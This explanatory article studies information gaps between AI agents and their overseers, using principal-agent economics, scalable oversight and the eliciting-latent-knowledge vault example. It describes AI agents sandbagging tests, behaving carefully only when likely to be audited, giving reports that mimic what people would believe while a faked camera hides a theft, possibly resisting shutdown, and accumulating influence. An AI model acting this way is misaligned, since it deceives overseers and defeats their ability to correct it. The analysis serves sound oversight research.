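# Information asymmetry between AI agents and human overseers: is it treated as unsolvable, and do audit trails change the answer?

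## What can an AI agent know that its overseer does not?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, usually with software tools, on someone's behalf. For example, a system that finds a supplier, compares offers and places the order is an agent, unlike a chatbot that only drafts an email to the supplier. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies the term to systems that can plan and execute complex tasks with only limited human involvement. Kolt writes that these systems usually consist of a language model connected to outside storage, which serves as memory, and to websites and other software through which it acts.

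The overseer is the person or body responsible for checking and correcting the agent. Information asymmetry exists when the agent knows something relevant to its task that the overseer does not. Here, an agent "knows" something if the information reached it and could affect what it did. Whether language models have beliefs in any richer sense is contested, but the problem of oversight arises either way.

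Economists studied such information gaps long before anyone built AI agents. In 1973, Stephen Ross defined an agency relationship as one in which one party, the agent, acts for or represents another, the principal, in some domain of decisions. The principal is often also the overseer, but not always. When someone buys supplies for a hospital, the hospital is the principal and the manager who checks the orders is the overseer.

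Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, divided the resulting problems into two types. With hidden action, the principal cannot see what the agent did and cannot infer it from the outcome, because chance also affects the outcome. For example, a patient who recovers slowly cannot tell whether the physician was careless or the illness was hard to treat. With hidden information, the agent acts on something it has observed and the principal has not, so the principal may see the action and still be unable to tell whether it was the right one.

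Hidden action and hidden information are often called moral hazard and adverse selection, two older terms from insurance, but usage is inconsistent. Arrow thought the insurance terms fitted only special cases. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) applies both terms to AI. It counts an agent's access to information that the principal lacks as moral hazard, and keeps adverse selection for the principal's ignorance of the agent's capabilities before delegation. The clearest convention uses moral hazard for hidden action and adverse selection only for hidden information that exists before the principal assigns the task. Under that convention, an organisation faces adverse selection when it deploys an AI agent in a new setting without knowing what the agent can do, much as an employer does when hiring on the strength of an interview.

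An overseer and an agent may also both know what happened but be unable to prove it to anyone else. Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, treat this "nonverifiability" as a separate information problem. CORE Econ's *Unit 10 Market successes and failures* includes it in hidden action, which it defines as anything that the principal cannot observe or a court cannot verify. The distinction matters for records because a file that satisfies the hospital's manager may not satisfy a judge.

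### One purchase, four questions

In a hypothetical case, a hospital's purchasing agent orders 500 pump filters at $12 each. The hospital's transaction log, which records completed exchanges, lists the order's supplier, price and time. It doesn't show that the agent declined another supplier's offer of $9 per filter, why it declined, or whether the filters fit the pumps.

A manager who wants to check this purchase needs to find out what the agent did, what it saw, why it acted as it did, and whether the result is any good. These four questions are a working list, not a standard taxonomy, and they don't divide neatly between the economists' two types.

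The log shows part of what the agent did. An accurate entry shows that the agent placed the order, but the order may be the last of forty steps. The log records only completed exchanges, so it omits earlier steps such as searches, messages to suppliers, forms filled in with hospital data, and offers the agent turned down. The agent may also have delegated some of the work to other agents, and Kolt points out that a human principal can know even less about such a subagent than the agent that appointed it does.

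The agent saw the $9 offer. At that price the same quantity would have cost $4,500, so the manager is unaware of a possible saving of $1,500. She can see the $12 order but can't tell whether it was the best one available, which is hidden information in Arrow's sense. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, explain why AI systems produce this gap by default, even when the agent isn't trying to hide anything. A language model works from a bounded stretch of text, its context window, and whatever an agent has read there stays private unless the agent or the software around it passes it on.

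A log can record what an agent did without showing why. The $9 filter may have been the wrong size or may have taken six weeks to deliver. The agent may have misread a price per filter as a price per pack, or followed text that someone planted on the other supplier's page to steer it. The log entry would be the same in every case. The manager can ask the agent, but its answer is another output of the system she is trying to check. Rauba and colleagues regard such explanations as typically after-the-fact accounts, and they cite earlier experiments in which models' written reasoning did not match what drove their answers. Inspecting the model does not settle the question either, because engineers can read every parameter but struggle to work out what computation the parameters carry out. The economist Markus Brunnermeier uses the term "asymmetric understanding" for the case in which an overseer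 has all the data but still cannot interpret the agent's decision rule in concepts she has.

*Is the result any good?* The agent may not know this either. If it never checked the pump model, neither it nor the manager knows whether the filters fit, so strictly speaking there is no information asymmetry. A technician could find out in minutes by trying one filter in one pump. Other results are harder to judge. Kolt gives the example of an investment adviser's decision. On the day the adviser makes it, there may be no information or standard by which anyone could evaluate it.

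### When not knowing does harm

In most delegation, the overseer doesn't know everything the agent knows, and this is usually harmless. If the agent pursues what the hospital wants, judges correctly and truthfully reports what the hospital needs to know, the manager loses nothing by never learning of the $9 offer. Rauba and colleagues accept at the outset that asymmetry alone is not a problem when aims coincide and reports are true.

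Laffont and Martimort draw the same conclusion from the history of economics, that an incentive problem requires both conflicting objectives and information that only one side holds. An earlier literature, the theory of teams, studied firms whose members each held different information but shared one objective. Those firms had a coordination problem but no incentive problem. If instead the agent has its own aims but no private information, the principal can write a contract that controls it completely.

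Suppose the purchasing agent's training rewarded orders that went through without a query. A familiar supplier at $12 draws fewer queries than an unknown one at $9, so the agent picks the familiar one. The hospital pays $1,500 more to avoid queries, and the manager can't object because she can't see that the agent made this choice.

The conflict can arise even if the agent has acquired no goal of its own. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compares ways of communicating people's preferences to an AI agent that chooses between risky options for them, and attributes a new kind of principal-agent problem to people's inability to say fully what they want. Perhaps nobody at the hospital ever told the agent how much a reliable delivery date is worth. The manager and the agent then each have information that the other lacks.

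An agent can also cause harm by mistake. Even with the right aims, it can misread a specification sheet, and an overseer who cannot see the sheet will not catch the error. Kolt lists this as one way AI agents differ from the agents in economics textbooks. Economists worry mainly about motivation, but the problem with an AI agent is often competence, especially on tasks unlike those in its training data.

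An agent's private information may go unused even when the agent and its overseer share aims and judge soundly. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, models a warehouse robot and an operator who earn the same payoff. The robot proposes a fast grab from a high shelf. Its sensors, which the operator cannot read, show that the shelf bracket is about to give way. The grab is worth +430 to the pair if the rack is sound and −840 if the bracket fails. The operator puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, so her estimate is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49, and she would let the grab go ahead even if the robot asked for her attention. Asking would also reduce their shared payoff by 100. The robot does not ask because it expects the question to change nothing, and the stack comes down.

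The pair could have done better if the robot had asked whenever it detected a hazard, and the operator had treated the question as a sign of danger and stopped the grab. The robot does not know her priorities and assigns a 50% chance that the accident would be a loss of 840 to her. On those odds, this policy gains 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 on average over never asking. Tong chose the numbers to illustrate the point, and the main results concern a single round; over repeated rounds the operator can learn from outcomes and from the robot's questions. The example still shows that, in addition to the usual formula of shared aims and truthful reports, the report has to be worth sending and the overseer has to believe it.

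### How an AI agent differs from an employee

Economists and lawyers developed their theories of agency for humans, and AI agents differ from humans in some ways that help the overseer. Most of an employee's working day leaves no trace, but everything a software agent reads and writes passes through computers, and whoever runs those computers can keep all of it. They can also copy the agent, which no employer can do with a purchasing clerk. Kolt quotes the observation that people can duplicate a single trained system as often as they like. With access, the hospital's engineers could start a copy from the moment before the order, remove the $12 supplier from the search results, and see whether the copy accepts the $9 offer.

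Replaying an agent's run may not reproduce the original, because language models usually choose their words with some randomness and the supplier may have changed its page since. A set of reruns under varied conditions shows what the agent tends to do, which is indirect evidence of why it acted as it did the first time. A hospital that rents its agent from a vendor may also hold only part of the record.

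Other differences put the overseer at a disadvantage. A manager knows roughly what a clerk wants, since most people want pay, promotion and low stress, and can write a contract that offers those things. An AI agent's aims come from training, and its overseer may not know what aims the training produced. Kolt cites the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who note that robots "don't necessarily care about money", so a bonus may not motivate them. A developer could train an agent to care about its own resources, but that would create the conflict of interest that bonuses are meant to fix.

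Rauba and colleagues are more hopeful about incentives. They argue that because developers train language-model agents to optimise an objective, the economist's model of a utility-maximiser may suit these agents better than it suits people. But training a system on an objective does not establish that the system pursues it, and the same paper stresses simulated tests in which models acted on goals that nobody had deliberately given them. If that evidence is right, the designer of an incentive scheme does not know what the agent is maximising, though it may well be maximising something.

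An overseer may also have too many records to read. Suppose that the purchasing agent places 300 orders a day and that the full record of each takes twenty minutes to read. Reading them all would take 100 hours of staff time for every day of purchasing. Rauba and colleagues note that monitoring stops being practical once it takes longer than the task itself. Other AI systems could do the reading instead. Kolt calls this direction promising but potentially perilous, because the monitoring agents can fail in the same ways as the agents they monitor. Research on it is called scalable oversight, meaning methods by which a weaker or busier overseer can reliably supervise a more capable system.

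### Four strengths of the claim "unsolvable"

In 1968 Arrow wrote, in a passage that Laffont and Martimort quote, that "the principal can never hope to completely check the agent's performance". His reason was that the principal chooses the agent for specialised knowledge. A principal with enough money could hire a second specialist, so Arrow's reason rules out complete checking only by this principal, with the skills she has, although the quoted sentence alone can be read as saying that complete checking is impossible. Statements about AI agents are often ambiguous in the same way, and "unsolvable" can mean at least four different things.

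The strongest claim is that the problem is impossible to solve in principle because no method could extract the answer from the evidence. Suppose an agent makes a purchase for a hospital, and only the transaction log survives. The log entry is the same whether the agent saw a rival offer of $9 or no rival offer at all, so no analysis of the entry can tell the two cases apart. This impossibility is real, but it depends on what evidence was kept. If the hospital had saved the pages the agent opened, an overseer could check whether the agent saw the $9 offer.

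A weaker claim is that no single method gives the right answer for every possible agent and task. Even if this is true, a method could still work on nearly all filter purchases, or on every agent that its builders designed to be easy to check. People who conclude from the lack of a general guarantee that a particular case is hopeless are making a different claim.

"Unsolved today" means that no method is reliable enough yet, but nobody has shown that such a method is impossible. The agent's reason for declining the $9 offer probably belongs in this category, at least when the reason lies in the model's internal computation and not in an instruction that an engineer could look up.

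Last, a problem may be solvable at a cost. The manager can send a technician to try a filter, or have a clerk call three suppliers. This makes sense only if it saves more than it costs, so she should not spend $2,000 of staff time to recover $1,500. Laffont and Martimort similarly treat the consequences of private information as one category of the costs of doing business. In economic models, those costs can include an agency rent, which is a gain the agent keeps above the cost of its effort because the principal cannot fully observe the agent.

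A single argument can mix the claim that the asymmetry is unsolved today with the claim that it will persist. Rauba and colleagues consider the objection that the asymmetry is not fundamental, because better technology will let AI systems observe one another completely. They first reply that agents may hold task-relevant information in internal representations that nobody can interpret. They call this plausible, but it supports only the claim that the asymmetry is unsolved today. They also reply that even a gap that technology could close will tend to persist, because monitoring takes substantial resources. An overseer who reads and checks everything has done much of the work she delegated. This second reply does not depend on any assumption about a model's internals.

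## Does economics treat such a gap as unsolvable?

Economists mostly treat the gap as a cost. A principal who cannot watch her agent can still pay for results, and economists use principal-agent theory to work out how much worse she does than if she could watch. Rauba and colleagues give the example of a gold mine whose owner never sees how hard the miner works. The miner shirks on a flat wage, and the owner's expected profit is $1,000. A $100 bonus for a rich find gives the miner enough reason to work hard and raises the expected profit to about $1,433, even though the owner still can't see the work.

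In economics, the "first-best" is the result a fully informed principal could get. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, summarise the finding from contract theory that contracts can sometimes reach the first-best despite hidden information, but in general they cannot. This is a limited impossibility claim, because a principal who usually can't do as well as she could with full information may still find delegation worthwhile.

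### What a record is worth

In *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979), the economist Bengt Holmström showed when extra information lets a principal write a better contract. The principal sees an outcome, such as profit, that depends on both the agent's effort and luck. She may also see a second signal, such as a supervisor's note. The signal can improve the contract whenever it carries information about the agent's action that the outcome does not, even if the signal is very noisy.

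The signal y is worthless only if the probability of seeing it together with the outcome x, given the agent's action a, splits into two factors, g(x, y) × h(x, a). In that case, once the principal knows x, the chance of each y is the same whatever the agent did. Holmström assumes that the agent dislikes risk, so the principal must pay more on average when pay depends on luck. An informative signal lets the principal tie pay more closely to effort and less to luck. The result does not include the cost of collecting the signal.

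A small example shows how large the gain can be. Suppose the hospital employs a human purchasing clerk who has no better job to go to. The example assumes that pay cannot be negative, instead of assuming that the clerk dislikes risk. Checking the specification before an order takes effort that the clerk considers equivalent to losing 2 in pay, and it raises the chance that the parts fit from 0.5 to 0.9. The manager sees only whether the parts fit, and pays a bonus if they do.

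Care raises the clerk's chance of the bonus by 0.4, so it is worth the effort only if 0.4 times the bonus is at least 2. The smallest bonus that works is therefore 5. A careful clerk then expects 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, which exceeds the effort of 2 by 2.5, the agency rent. Another clerk might offer to do the job for a bonus of 4, but care would then add only 1.6 to expected pay, less than the effort of 2, so the manager should expect careless work. The floor on pay prevents the manager from recovering the rent by charging 2.5 for the job up front.

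If a record flags half of all careless runs and no careful ones, the manager can pay the bonus only for unflagged success. A random check of half the orders would do the same if the clerk could not hide carelessness from it. A careful clerk still earns the bonus with probability 0.9, while a careless one earns it with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The bonus must now satisfy 0.65 × bonus = 2, which gives about 3.08. More generally, if the record flags a share d of careless runs, the rent is (1 − d) / (0.4 + 0.5d).

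| Careless runs caught | Bonus | Expected pay | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.00 | 4.50 | 2.50 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.44 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| Half | 3.08 | 2.77 | 0.77 |
| All | 2.22 | 2.00 | 0 |

With a perfect record, the manager is in effect paying for care itself, so the rent falls to zero. Even the poor record in the second row saves her 0.50 per order. Some false alarms would add little to expected pay. If the half-effective record also flagged one careful run in ten, expected pay would rise only from 2.77 to 2.89.

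The rent is a transfer from the hospital to the clerk, so it isn't a loss to the two of them together. They lose value when the manager decides that care is too expensive to pay for. Suppose an order that fits is worth 8 to the hospital. Care then adds 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 in value for 2 in effort, so it ought to happen. Without a record, care costs the manager 4.5, which is more than the 3.2 it adds, so she does better to pay no bonus and accept careless work. With the half-effective record, care costs her only 2.77, so she pays for it.

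An informative record lowers the cost of hidden action only if the manager can make some reward or penalty depend on what it shows. If the record could detect carelessness only in orders that had already failed, the bonus would stay at 5, because the clerk earns nothing for a failure and the manager has nothing left to withhold.

### When the contract leaves things out

The manager in this example knew exactly what counted as care, what it cost and what it achieved, but real contracts omit much of this. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield start from an ideal, the complete contingent contract, which would align agent and principal perfectly by setting the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance. Nobody can write such a contract, because drafters do not foresee everything, drafting takes effort, and courts cannot verify some of the facts that matter.

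They argue that an AI system's reward function, the rule that scores its behaviour in training, is incomplete for similar reasons. Designers overlook side effects or decide that a fuller specification isn't worth the engineering effort. Nobody yet knows how to implement some rewards, much as no court could verify some contract terms. Other gaps are deliberate. Parties leave a contract open because they expect to renegotiate when they know more, and designers plan to revise a reward after seeing the behaviour it produces.

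This literature also warns that rewarding recorded results can harm the parts of a job that go unrecorded. If the hospital has a good record of prices but none of suppliers' reliability, a strong bonus for low prices will push the clerk towards cheap suppliers who deliver late. Economists have shown that the principal may then do better by weakening the incentive on the measurable task. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to AI, arguing that training hard on what the designer can measure may degrade performance on what she can't. An overseer who rewards an agent based on its log runs the same risk with everything the log omits.

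They describe another result in which knowing less helps the principal. If she has both the right to overrule the agent and the information to do it well, the agent has less reason to find things out. By staying uninformed, she commits herself not to interfere, and the agent may then learn more. For AI, this would mean a trade-off between giving overseers the information they need and getting the best work from the system. The authors call their conclusions about such strategic systems speculative.

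Human contracts work partly because law and custom fill the gaps. A clerk told to buy the cheapest filter knows not to buy a stolen one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI systems that could similarly fill gaps in their instructions. Such systems would reduce the harm from an incomplete reward function, but the overseer would still have to find out whether they had filled the gaps as she would.

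### Would AI agents earn large rents?

In 2019 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a gradual loss of human control in which AI systems pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want, and some of them come to seek influence. The economist Robin Hanson read this as a claim that agency rents would grow so large that delegation left people worse off than before. Losses on that scale are not typical in the large economics literature on agency failures. Hanson therefore put the burden of argument on anyone who says AI will be radically different.

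Christiano thinks his scenario could happen even if AI systems earned only ordinary rents. They could accumulate those rents, and the main loss would come later, when they had more influence over the future than people did. Principal-agent models measure what an agent extracts while doing the job, not what it does with the proceeds. If a clerk saves her bonuses for twenty years and then buys the hospital's main supplier, her rent in the model is still 2.5 per order. Hanson's argument therefore counts against the claim that delegation itself must become ruinous, but it does not settle whether people would lose influence over the long run.

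The size of AI agents' rents is an open question. Harder tasks and weaker monitoring tend to raise rents, while cheap copying could increase competition between AI agents, which would tend to lower them. Existing models are a poor guide because their results depend heavily on the details of each case, and few include a principal who reasons less well than her agent. They also usually assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. This assumption rules out a catastrophe caused by an action nobody had thought of, so models that make it cannot show that such a catastrophe is unlikely. Hanson replies, correctly, that critics can complain about unrealistic assumptions in any field of theory, but this one excludes the event in dispute.

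### Nobody pays a model a wage

The contract example worked because the clerk wanted money. Kolt groups the usual remedies into incentives before delegation, monitoring during it and enforcement afterwards, and doubts that they will work as well on AI agents. An agent that is indifferent to bonuses may be just as indifferent to fines, prison and disgrace. A principal can dismiss a human agent, but shutting down an AI agent may be very disruptive if much depends on it, and a capable agent might resist. Developers could train agents to value their own freedom so that the threat of losing it would deter them, but this would give the agents a reason to resist being shut down.

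Kolt cites the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who say it is circular to ask people to check systems that exist to outperform people. Monitoring also only identifies problems, so someone still has to act on them. Even so, Kolt claims only that the conventional tools "might not be effective", and calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents' activity visible and assign liability for harm. Liability can fall on a company, which does respond to financial penalties.

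Economists who apply the theory to AI have an answer to the point about wages. Developers train a model by making high-scoring behaviour more likely and low-scoring behaviour less likely, so the training reward partly serves the purpose that pay serves for an employee. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) build a formal theory on this basis in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*. They point out that raising a score need not cost any money and that nothing limits the size of the reward.

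These two differences would remove the rent from the clerk example even without a record. The manager could give an AI agent a reward of +2.5 when the parts fit and −2.5 when they don't. A careful agent would then expect 0.9 × 2.5 − 0.1 × 2.5 = 2, which equals the cost of care, and a careless one would expect zero. Slightly increasing both the reward and the penalty would make care strictly better. If an AI agent responded to training reward as the clerk responds to pay, hidden action would cost the hospital nothing in this case.

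### Agents that can hide ability but not fake it

Bergemann and colleagues consider a designer who knows neither an AI agent's preferences nor its capabilities, which together make up the agent's "type". Capabilities are the actions the agent can take and the information it can obtain. The agent first makes a report, which could be a score on a safety test, answers in an interview, or a record of behaviour during a trial period. It then receives a recommended plan and a schedule of rewards, observes something about its situation, and acts.

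The model assumes that a capable system can fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, but that a weak system cannot pass a test beyond its ability. Under this assumption, a revelation principle holds: if any arrangement of tests, messages and rewards achieves some outcome, so does a simple one in which the agent does best by reporting its type honestly and following the recommended plan. The designer can therefore limit her search to these simple arrangements, which must deter an agent from lying, from disobeying, and from lying first so as to disobey more profitably afterwards.

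Whether tests then help depends on how agents' ability and bias are related. In the paper's sandbagging example, the right action is a number between 0 and 1. Here it represents the order the hospital needs, as a share of the largest it could ever need. An agent with bias b always wants to order b more than the hospital needs. The designer can cap the order. If she fully understands the agent, the best cap is 1 − b or the largest order the agent can manage, whichever is smaller.

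Suppose a weak agent can order up to 0.6 and has a bias of 0.1, while a strong agent can order up to 1 and has a bias of 0.5. The best caps are 0.6 for the weak agent and 0.5 for the strong one. The strong agent therefore gains by failing the test, because it then gets the looser cap. Bergemann and colleagues show that when bias rises with ability in this way, testing is no better for the designer than a single cap for everyone.

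With the biases swapped, the best caps are 0.5 for the weak agent and 0.9 for the strong one. The strong agent now gains by showing what it can do, and the weak agent cannot imitate it, so the designer does as well as if she had known both agents' types from the start. The same information gap does lasting damage under the original biases but none under the swapped ones, and nobody knows which case describes future AI systems.

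### What a weak overseer should control

The paper also studies a weak monitor that supervises a stronger agent. The monitor can neither do the task nor tell what the right action is. It can detect the strong agent's bias, perhaps by reading the agent's written reasoning, and it has a bias of its own. The human decides how much power to give it:

- With approval, the monitor either lets the agent act freely or imposes a fixed default order of 0.5.
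- With bounded delegation, it sets limits and the agent chooses within them.
- With reward design, it sets the agent's rewards, and so can steer the agent to whatever the monitor itself prefers.

The paper's formulas give the human's expected loss, measured as the squared error in the order. The figures below are for a monitor with a bias of 0.1.

| Monitor's power | Strong agent has no bias | Strong agent has bias 0.3 |
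|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0 | 0.090 |
| Bounded delegation | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Reward design | 0.010 | 0.010 |

A monitor with more power can make better use of what it knows about the agent, but its own bias also affects the result more. If the strong agent is probably unbiased, the human should limit the monitor to approval. On these numbers, bounded delegation becomes the best choice once the chance of a biased agent passes about 9%, and reward design once it passes about 12%.

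The human can do better still by limiting the monitor to a menu of reward schedules, each of which cancels one specific bias. If the monitor picks the schedule that matches the agent's true bias, the strong agent orders exactly the right amount. A monitor with a bias of 0.1 would like to understate the agent's bias by 0.1 to get slightly larger orders. To deter this, every schedule also permits an absurd order, such as one of size 1.8, with a reward that attracts the agent only if the monitor has understated the agent's bias. A similar order at the opposite extreme deters overstatement. In this case the monitor loses 0.010 on average if it is honest and 0.056 if it lies.

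This menu gives the human the first-best result, and the human needs to know only an upper limit on the monitor's bias. This is a strong counterexample to the idea that a weaker overseer can never control a stronger agent. But the proof assumes that the monitor observes the strong agent's bias perfectly, and real overseers lack much of their needed information precisely because they can't do this. The result also requires the agent to respond exactly as predicted, even when the menu offers a reward for an absurd action.

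Bergemann and colleagues obtain an even broader result for groups of agents. By scoring each agent's report against the reports of the others, a designer can in theory get the group to follow any plan it is able to carry out. She must know what each type of agent believes about the others, and those beliefs must differ from type to type. The authors present this as a benchmark. (Debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge, is another way to use agents to discipline agents.)

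### How far training reward resembles pay

An evaluator can base a reward only on what she can identify. Bergemann and colleagues classify designs by how well she measures the action and the state of the world, so an exact record of actions is only part of what she needs. If a log shows every order but not what the hospital needed, the manager has to reward an order of 500 filters the same way whether the hospital needed 500 or 50. The weak-monitor result avoids this problem because the strong agent sees the true need, so the reward only has to cancel the agent's bias. Rewards can achieve the first-best outcome when both measures are exact, but they are futile when both are missing.

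It is also unclear how well the word "preferences" describes a trained model. Bergemann and colleagues say it can refer literally to whatever training has reinforced, or loosely to consistent choices. They cite evidence that larger models choose more consistently, but concede that measured preferences can change with the prompt. They call the paper preliminary and its examples stylised. The framework also covers only a single round, whereas a real designer would revise the rules after seeing what the agent did.

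The comparison between reward and pay is weakest after training ends. An employee expects to be paid next month, but a deployed model may receive no further reward, and its behaviour then depends on what it learned. *Alignment as equilibrium design* also approaches alignment through incentives and correction, and the same difficulty comes up in discussion of that work. A designer who wants good behaviour even where she cannot check it has to ask how training generalises to those cases.

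Suppose the hospital's developers reward a purchasing agent for care on the orders they audit. The agent may learn to be careful on every order, or only on orders that look likely to be audited. Either way, it earns the same reward in training. Bergemann and colleagues describe how selection can favour the second behaviour without any planning by the model. Developers retrain or remove a system when they detect misconduct, so undetected misconduct survives.

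## How have alignment researchers stated the problem?

An overseer who rewards an agent for an action has to judge that action, and her judgment should take account of everything the agent knew when it acted. But the agent may know something she doesn't that would change her judgment. Paul Christiano called this the informed oversight problem in 2016.

Christiano's example was an agent that is trained to produce original creative work but plagiarizes an obscure book. An overseer who has never seen the book gives the result a high score, so training makes copying more likely. Being cleverer than the agent may not help her, because the agent needs only one source to copy from, while she would have to search every possible source to rule copying out. This worried Christiano because his proposals for training safe AI relied on an overseer more capable than the agent, and the example suggested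 that even such an overseer could reward the wrong thing. He later added a note that informed oversight no longer seemed to him the most serious difficulty.

Christiano kept working on the problem anyway. In a later version, the agent defends a computer system against attackers. He pointed out that the overseer can observe everything the agent observes and still fail if she doesn't understand everything it understands.

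Researchers use the term scalable oversight for two different problems. In one, the overseer lacks time. Amodei and colleagues (2016) described this problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, where they asked how to make an agent respect the parts of its objective that take too long to check often during training. In their example, a cleaning robot should throw away rubbish but keep anything that might belong to someone. Its owner could judge any single object correctly, but answering the robot's questions about every object would take too much of her time.

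*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) uses "scalable oversight" to mean the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. The overseer lacks ability, so giving her more time may not help. A hospital manager who would need 100 hours to read one day's purchasing records has the problem that Amodei and colleagues describe, and software that picks out the suspicious orders might solve it. With the problem that Bowman and colleagues describe, she could read every line and still be unable to tell whether an order was sound.

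### A diamond in a vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu gave the most detailed statement of the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), which they wrote at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano led. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, means getting a model to report what it knows, including facts that its overseer cannot see.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. The vault has a camera and many locks, motors and other devices. Its owner doesn't know how to operate them, so an AI system does it for her. The system uses a *predictor*, a model that takes what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

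The video can still show what looks like the diamond after the real one is gone. Some sequences of actions might lead someone to put a fake on the pedestal or a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. To forecast the video correctly, the predictor would have to predict that someone would tamper with the camera. Its computation would therefore contain the fact the owner needs, but the video she sees would not show it.

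Christiano and colleagues add a *reporter*, a second output that shares the predictor's computation and answers the owner's questions, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" An honest "no" would be enough for her to reject the plan, even if she never learned how the theft worked.

### Two reporters with the same score

The obvious way to train a reporter is to use questions that people can answer. A weak AI operates the vault, so any tampering is clumsy enough for people to notice, and they label each scene correctly. The developers hope that a reporter trained on these easy scenes will also answer honestly about hard ones.

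This training could produce either of two reporters:

- The *direct translator* looks up what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, for instance, the translator finds the point where the diamond is and checks whether it lies inside the vault.
- The *human simulator* takes the predicted video and the actions, works out what a person would conclude from them, and gives that as its answer.

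| What happens | Direct translator: "Is the diamond there?" | Human simulator: "Is the diamond there?" |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy thief takes it in view of the camera | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a faked camera image | No | Yes |

The training scenes resemble the first two rows, where both reporters give the same answers and so get the same score. Their answers differ only in the third row, and nobody can reliably label scenes of that kind. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which of the two reporters training would produce.

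Mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator. If people mislabel 10 of 1,000 scenes because the video misled them, the simulator reproduces their mistakes and matches all 1,000 labels. The direct translator answers those 10 correctly, so it matches only 990 labels and training penalises it.

The same ambiguity would arise if the hospital trained its purchasing agent to answer questions about its orders. If asked whether the filters fit the pumps, the agent might report what it found in the specification, or what the manager would conclude from the documents in the file. The two answers would agree on every order she could check herself. The agent could learn to answer the second way without intending to deceive anyone, because that rule also fits the training data.

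Any such proposal faces the difficulty of defining what it means for a model to "know" something, and Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition. They work with cases in which they think the word is hard to dispute. In these cases, the question is about something concrete, the model understands the question, and its answer is plainly wrong. The model also relies on the true fact to do its main task, as the predictor does when it forecasts a faked video.

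### Why more cameras are not enough

The owner could install more cameras and have them watch one another, so that a thief would have to fool them all. Christiano and colleagues think many independent sensors are a good precaution, but they don't want to rely on them because a sufficiently capable system might find a plan that defeats every camera. They also don't want the owner to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from her own security system. Neither objection shows that extra cameras would fail against a particular system, and they might work perfectly well against a weak one.

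A new instrument can close an information gap completely. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Neptune. Astronomers had inferred the planet's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and in September 1846 Johann Galle saw it through a telescope.

Other gaps remain because people can't interpret what the instrument shows. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that navigates with a camera and LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light. A human receives both feeds, so she has the same data as the drone. But she can't interpret the sets of points from the LiDAR, and the drone may estimate the size and distance of nearby objects much better than she can. Another LiDAR unit would give her more data that she can't interpret.

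A log is one more sensor, and it has both of these limits. It can accurately store a web page on which the supplier lied, or a delivery scan for a box that held the wrong parts. It can also be accurate but useless to its reader. In the vault story, Christiano and colleagues let the people who label scenes see the video and the system's full action sequence, which amounts to a complete log, but these people can't work out what a long sequence of commands to unfamiliar machinery will do.

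This makes the vault a much harder case than the hospital's purchases. The purchasing agent's searches and emails are in ordinary language, so a manager with a full record could follow most of them. Records narrow the information gap more when a person can understand each step, and the vault's designers assumed that a person could not.

### Looking for the case that breaks a proposal

ARC's method is a game on paper between a "builder" and a "breaker". The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker describes a scenario in which that training would produce a bad reporter, and the builder may argue that the scenario is implausible. If the scenario remains plausible, the proposal fails, even if the scenario is very unlikely.

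Christiano and colleagues chose this severe standard because they fear that a method that works on today's systems could fail soon after systems surpass people, leaving little time to replace it. The standard also lets them quickly reject a proposal on paper, without building it. In most of their cases, both the predictor and the human reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. Real models are messier, but the researchers argue that a sound method should not fail merely because a model reasons this way.

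In one proposal, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels each scene with the correct answer. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could discover. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. The observers check numbers 12, 17 and 90 and conclude that nothing is wrong. A reporter that imitates the observers gives the wrong answer, and training penalises it.

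The breaker replies with a better imitator, a reporter that still reasons only with human concepts but does so thoroughly and checks all hundred weaknesses. It detects everything the operator can devise, except tricks that would also fool the predictor, so it scores as highly as the direct translator. Later the AI uses an attack that depends on a fact about transistors that no human knows. The predictor represents the attack correctly, but the reporter answers that the diamond is safe.

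Christiano and colleagues consider whether people could first learn the missing facts with help from AI assistants, assuming that methods such as debate make those assistants honest. They still find a counterexample, because training a model that predicts well may take much less computation than training one that can explain its knowledge to people. They compare a future system that predicts how proteins fold with one that can also say why. The counterexample depends on ARC's own requirement that a solution take only slightly more computation than training the model without it. Someone willing to use far more computation could still regard the problem as solvable.

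A different kind of proposal is based on how the reporter computes its answer. The predictor works out that a robber takes the diamond before it works out the final video. The direct translator can therefore answer early, while the human simulator needs the final video, because a later frame might reveal the theft. The builder penalises reporters for reading the late stages of the predictor's computation and for doing much computation of their own, which should favour the translator.

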